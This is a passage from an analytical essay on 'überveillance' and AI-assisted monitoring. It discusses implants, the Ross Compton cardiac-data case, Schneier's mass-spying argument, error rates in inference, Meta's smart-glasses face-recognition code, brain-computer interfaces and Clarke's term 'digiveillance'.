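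The Michaels were quoting someone else's sales forecast, and they had said that überveillance was not yet fully here. Some related research was less careful. Perakslis and Michael defined RFID implants themselves as "an omnipresent electronic surveillance", although a passive tag responds only to a nearby reader. Describing short-range tags this way can make unfounded fears seem more plausible. CSIS's *Fear, Uncertainty, and Doubt about Human Microchips* recounts that during the pandemic more than 44,000 Facebook users shared a false claim that Bill Gates planned to implant trackable chips through vaccination. The Michaels were not the source of that claim.

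Clarke also told M.G. Michael that he felt "discomfort" with the use of "666", the number of the beast in Revelation. He preferred evidence from the physical world and doubted that such symbolism would persuade the uncommitted, but he accepted other approaches as legitimate. He read the passage's intensity as expressing revulsion at bodily intrusion and malevolent power.

His criticism seems right for public policy, since people who don't share the belief need another reason to support a law. But religious objections still matter in practice. Graveling and colleagues warn that compulsory chipping could breach laws against religious discrimination and would need exemptions. An employer may therefore have to offer an alternative to a worker who objects because of Revelation, even if the employer doesn't accept the worker's reading of it.

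### What Clarke and Martin would do

Clarke proposes several layers of protection that reinforce one another. Natural protections include cost and competition between organisations. Organisational protections include rules that keep data accurate and secure, and technical ones include tools that limit what others can collect. The last layer is regulation, where Clarke rejects industry self-regulation and wants laws with binding codes and a watchdog that has the money and power to enforce them. He also wants privacy groups to publish their own standards, because industry and government write the existing ones for themselves.

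The natural layer has provided most of the protection against implants so far, because few people wanted them. That protection could disappear if chips became cheaper or much more useful, which is a reason to have the other layers ready.

Martin describes five tactics organisations use to reduce public outrage over surveillance: hiding it, disparaging its targets, giving it a plausible justification, sending complaints to official bodies, and intimidating or rewarding people. He says campaigners can counter each of these by exposing hidden monitoring, telling the stories of the people it affects, challenging claims that it works, building public support and helping people to resist. He asks readers to imagine a monthly statement listing who had collected data about them and why.

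For workplace chips, this advice would mean asking why a card or wristband wouldn't be enough, and whether staff know that the door system logs its use. It would also mean treating a free chip or a "chip party", like the one at the Wisconsin company, as an inducement.

Martin trusts regulation less than Clarke does. His example is compulsory drug testing in American workplaces, which opponents fought in the courts during the 1980s. The effort took time and money away from other forms of opposition, and the Supreme Court eventually supported testing. Drug testing is a better guide than the chip laws to how hard it would be to restrict implants once employers relied on them, because testing was already in use and had powerful defenders. Washington's chip law passed the state Senate by 48 votes to 0, but employers were not using the chips and had little to lose.

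## How does the concept apply to monitoring by AI?

The Michaels appear to have written much more about devices than about AI. Their work on inference applies most directly to AI. In 2010 they remarked that überveillance could be used to predict how a person would behave, and they later paid more attention to what companies can infer from the data that devices collect. Their January 2026 retrospective is subtitled *A Reader*, which suggests a guide to this earlier literature more than a new theory of AI.

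### From identity chips to inference

Telephone companies have long measured traffic to plan network capacity. Michael, Michael and Perakslis (2015), in *Überveillance, the web of things, and people*, pointed out that personal devices also reveal the habits of individual households and users. From these habits and metadata (records of when, where and with whom someone communicates), a company can infer why its customers do things. This doesn't require an implant, and the paper's keywords include wearables and the internet of things.

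They called the result "precise knowledge", which is hard to reconcile with the Michaels' usual warning that omnipresence is not omniscience. The two claims are compatible if a company only needs to be right on average. A shop that sends nappy vouchers to a hundred customers can make a profit even if thirty of them have no baby, but a court can't accept that error rate when it convicts people.

In *Implantable Medical Device Tells All*, Katina Michael (2017) connected the term überveillance with medical implants. She also criticised Australia's metadata retention laws, and had earlier told a parliamentary committee that they meant blanket surveillance of residents and visitors. The article's title fits a criminal case then before an Ohio court, in which police used data from a man's heart implant as evidence against him.

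Ross Compton told police he was asleep when fire broke out at his house in September 2016. He said he woke, packed a suitcase and several bags, broke a window with his cane, threw the bags out and carried them to his car. According to Journal-News' *Prosecutor*, police got a warrant for data from his cardiac device, including his heart rate and rhythms before, during and after the fire. A cardiologist concluded that a man in his condition was highly unlikely to have done all this in the time he described. Prosecutors charged him with aggravated arson and insurance fraud, and he pleaded not guilty.

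The judge ruled in 2018 and again in 2019 that prosecutors could use the data at trial. Compton appealed, citing physician-patient privilege, but died in 2020 before the appeal court ruled. He had already lost a civil case on 14 July 2017 to his insurer, which did not want to pay for the damage (Insurance Journal, 2017).

No jury weighed the cardiologist's inference. The law professor Ryan Calo told Gizmodo it was "so implausible" that a cardiologist could tell from such data whether someone had committed a crime. The cardiologist had made a narrower judgement, about whether Compton's story was physically plausible. Even if the story was implausible, Compton may have misjudged how long he took. Police had other evidence, including petrol on his clothes.

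The case only partly fits the narrow sense of überveillance, continuous monitoring from inside the body. The device was always with Compton, but it recorded data for his doctors, and police read the data afterwards with a warrant. A human expert also drew the inference from one patient's records, and could not have done the same for a whole city.

### What AI changes

Monitoring can affect someone in four steps. Sensors collect data, software combines the data, a person or a model interprets it, and an institution acts on the result. AI changes the interpretation step the most.

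A delivery firm might give its drivers wristbands that record pulse and skin moisture all day, and use software to match the readings with each van's location and the driver's messages to the depot. A model labels one driver "angry" because his pulse rose just before he sent a curt message, and a scheduling program takes him off the afternoon round. The firm could have collected and combined the data without modern AI, but the model lets it cheaply compare every message with every pulse reading across the whole workforce, which no supervisor could have done.

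Katina Michael told Coda Story that computers used to store what people think, but "computers now know what we feel", because sensors can detect sweaty palms or a racing pulse without anyone having to ask. By her own argument about missing context, "know" is too strong, since a delivery driver's pulse may have risen because he had just carried a washing machine upstairs.

In *AI and Spying*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier distinguishes surveillance, which records where people go and whom they talk to, from spying, which captures what they say. Computers made surveillance cheap, but mass spying remained impractical because people still had to listen to the conversations and interpret them. Generative AI removes this limit because it can reduce an hour-long meeting to a page and sort millions of conversations by topic.

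AI also makes old recordings searchable. An agency could ask who had discussed a subject in the past month, or whether anyone had told a suspect what to do, without choosing its targets in advance. In *Slate* in December 2023, Schneier had already forecast an era of mass spying. People now routinely use AI to summarise and sort text, but he still presents mass spying by governments as a prediction.

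His argument adds interpretation, which the Michaels' definition leaves out. "Always on" and "always with you" describe how a system collects data, but a recording that nobody has time to interpret does limited harm. The work required to interpret conversations has protected most people's privacy, much as the work required to follow people once protected their movements. AI weakens that protection whether or not a person has an implant.

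### Better inference or more convincing errors?

Schneier writes that with AI "you can know everything about what everybody is talking about". The Michaels' distinction between omnipresence and omniscience is a good reply. One of Schneier's own examples is an automated search of location data for pairs of phones that approach each other, switch off, and switch on again an hour later while moving apart. He calls this a sign of a secret meeting, but it could equally be two friends at a concert.

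More data can still settle some questions. In the earlier example of the pharmacist and the missing morphine, the tracking log couldn't distinguish theft from an errand. If the hospital also recorded its telephone calls, a model might find a call in which a ward asked her for morphine, which would make an errand much more likely. AI can therefore narrow the gap between knowing where someone was and knowing what she was doing when the missing context is somewhere in the data, but it can't recover a request that a nurse made in an unmonitored corridor.

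Katina Michael told Coda Story that inference from habits might get the story right "maybe 95% of the time", and that nobody can or should infer the rest. Her figure was only illustrative, but a 5% error rate can lead a program to flag many innocent people. Suppose 100 people in a city of a million are planning a crime, and a program classifies 95% of the planners and 95% of everyone else correctly. It flags 95 planners and 49,995 innocent people, so fewer than one in 500 of the people it flags is planning anything. At 99.9% accuracy it would do far better, flagging about 100 planners and 1,000 innocent people, but most of those flagged would still be innocent.

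The harm from errors in monitoring data depends on whether anyone checks the data. Katina Michael once gave her students three days of her own GPS data, with a reading every 30 seconds, and asked them what she had been doing. Errors in the data placed her in Derby, England, between two stays in Kiama, Australia, and had her driving at 260 kilometres an hour. The students asked how she had made the trip, but none of them asked whether the data were wrong.

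This is a classroom anecdote with no comparison group, though it fits Calo's remark to Gizmodo that people tend to treat whatever a machine records as "gospel". An AI program that checked for impossible speeds would have caught the mistake at once, while one that wrote a fluent account of her visit to England would have made it more believable. Better inference should reduce errors, but people may check a usually reliable system less often, so the remaining errors could be harder to correct.

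### Smart glasses

The Michaels defined überveillance before today's smart glasses and AI-assisted brain implants existed, so applying the term to either is an interpretation, though Katina Michael has come close to doing so herself. In *The Crowdsourced Panopticon*, a review of Jeremy Weissman's book of that name, Michael (2023) suggested that anyone with a smartphone might count as a "photoborg", a mobile camera mounted on a body. The description fits smart glasses even better, since their camera points wherever the wearer's head turns. She also agreed with Weissman that networked devices would probably move inside many people's bodies, but she mentioned AI companies only in passing.

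Meta has worked on adding face recognition to its Ray-Ban smart glasses. In early June 2026, WIRED's *Meta Silently Added Face-Recognition Code for Its Smart Glasses to Millions* revealed code for the feature in the glasses' companion app, which WIRED said was on more than 50 million phones. The feature, called NameTag internally, would identify people in the camera's view and alert the wearer. Meta had never activated the code and removed it the day after the report. According to PetaPixel's *Meta Removes Facial Recognition Code from Ray-Ban Smart Glasses App* (2026), engineers reportedly considered a version that would have recognised only people already connected to the wearer on Meta's platforms.

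The dispute continued after the removal. In September, two parents and their children sued Meta over the unreleased software, according to AV Club's *More parents sue Meta over how it treats their children*. On 24 November, Germany's consumer protection association announced legal action against Meta and the makers of Ray-Ban over the glasses, according to Geo News' *Meta, Ray-Ban face lawsuit in Germany over smart glasses* (2026).

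A bystander whom the glasses identify is not under überveillance in the narrow sense, because the device is on someone else's face and the bystander can walk out of view. The broad sense, which includes combining many sources, would apply if a company combined the streams from many wearers, since a person who left one wearer's sight might soon enter another's. A single wearer whose glasses remind them of an acquaintance's name is hardly carrying out überveillance in either sense.

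The wearer's own position is closer to the narrow sense of überveillance. Constantin (2026), in *Smart glasses privacy reckoning*, reported in July that Meta was testing always-on "super-sensing" glasses. Someone who needs such glasses to see would have them on or nearby almost all the time, but could still take them off.

European regulators have focused on control of the data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy authorities, adopted its *Statement on Smart glasses* (2026) on 13 October. The Board warned that the glasses allow "near invisible" recording, that combining them with face or voice recognition poses a high risk in public spaces, and that people may change their behaviour just because they think someone could be filming.

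The board also explained that EU data protection law doesn't apply to a wearer who films for purely personal purposes, but does apply to the companies behind the glasses and the AI. If a company's AI answers the wearer's question by analysing a picture that includes strangers, the company may be legally responsible for the strangers' data. It then can't leave it to the wearer to inform them. These duties depend on who decides why and how to process the data, so the law can address much of what the Michaels feared whether or not a device is inside the body.

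### Brain-computer interfaces

A brain-computer interface records brain activity and turns it into signals a computer can use. According to *Do Brain-Decoding Devices Threaten People's Privacy?*, a November 2025 *Nature* article in Scientific American, about 90 people had received implanted interfaces over the previous two decades to control assistive technology. They were paralysed volunteers who used the implants to control computers, robotic arms or synthetic voices. No implanted interface was approved for general clinical use at that time.

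One volunteer, Nancy Smith, had lost the use of her limbs in a car crash and played simple tunes by imagining pressing piano keys. Her brain implant recorded from the motor cortex and from a region involved in planning. AI trained on her signals detected her intention to play hundreds of milliseconds before she consciously tried, and she said the piano seemed to play itself.

This comes closer to reading a person's mind than any location log does. But the system detected what Smith was about to do, not why she chose a tune. Other researchers are trying to decode more. The engineer Maryam Shanechi, who builds AI models of brain activity, is sceptical of predictions that such systems will infer people's inner lives, because what they can decode depends on training data that are hard to obtain.

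An implanted interface meets the bodily part of the narrow definition, but it need not always be on. *Superintelligence, Superintimate*, a 2026 essay hosted by MIT, describes a Stanford system that decodes inner speech from implanted electrodes with reasonable accuracy. Decoding starts only when the participant silently thinks a passphrase. A separate method that uses brain scans failed when participants did not cooperate. The main privacy risk the essay describes is that employers, insurers or states might press people to accept neural monitoring in the name of safety or productivity. An implant would fully meet the narrow definition if it sent someone else a continuous feed that the wearer couldn't stop.

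The technology gives some support to the Michaels' expectation that devices will move into the body. Katina Michael told Coda Story that a smartphone is less accurate than an embedded device could be. Brain recordings are also less precise when taken from outside the body, because electrodes on the scalp pick up the averaged activity of huge numbers of neurons, whereas implants can record from specific groups.

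Yet far more people use the less accurate devices. Scientific American reported that many thousands of enthusiasts have consumer headsets, which have less legal oversight than medical implants. In 2024 the Neurorights Foundation, a non-profit, examined the data policies of 30 companies that sell these headsets and found that nearly all had complete control over their users' data. Chile and four US states have passed laws to protect recordings of nerve activity. The ethicists Marcello Ienca and Nita Farahany fear that these laws do not cover what companies can infer by combining such recordings with other data, such as someone's mental health or politics.

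Many of the people Katina Michael spoke to in her research wanted to keep technology outside the body so that they could remove it for a day if they chose. This preference is sensible when the technology is a convenience. It is less help to someone who speaks through an implant, because switching off the device also means losing the ability to speak.

### Digiveillance as a rival term

Clarke, who coined "dataveillance", has proposed a newer word, "digiveillance", that covers all these cases. *Digiveillance as a Legitimate IS Research Domain* (Clarke, 2025) defines it as systematic monitoring of objects, spaces and people that draws on "born digital" data and relies on those data to interpret and manage the world. Born-digital data are digital from the start, like images from smart glasses and recordings from brain implants. Clarke dates the era of dataveillance to roughly 1980–2020 and presents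 digiveillance as building on it.

He mentions überveillance as one of several narrower ideas and associates it "in particular" with implanted chips. He now uses "omni-" or "supra-veillance" for the coordinated use of several channels of surveillance, which he had earlier given as one possible meaning of "über".

Digiveillance is the better general term for monitoring by AI. Its definition includes interpretation, requires no implant, and avoids arguments about how excessive the monitoring must be. Clarke also describes how, after the inference, organisations make decisions about people and act on them "without reality-checks and without accountability". An example would be a manager suspending Katina Michael's driving licence based on her faulty location data.

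The new term has had little time to spread. Clarke introduced it in a short draft paper meant to interest information-systems researchers in surveillance, a subject they had largely ignored. In July 2025, he searched 18,340 refereed articles in the field's main electronic library and found the word "surveillance" in only 29 abstracts.

Digiveillance is also too broad a term to distinguish a brain implant, which its user can't take off, from a traffic sensor or a pair of glasses.
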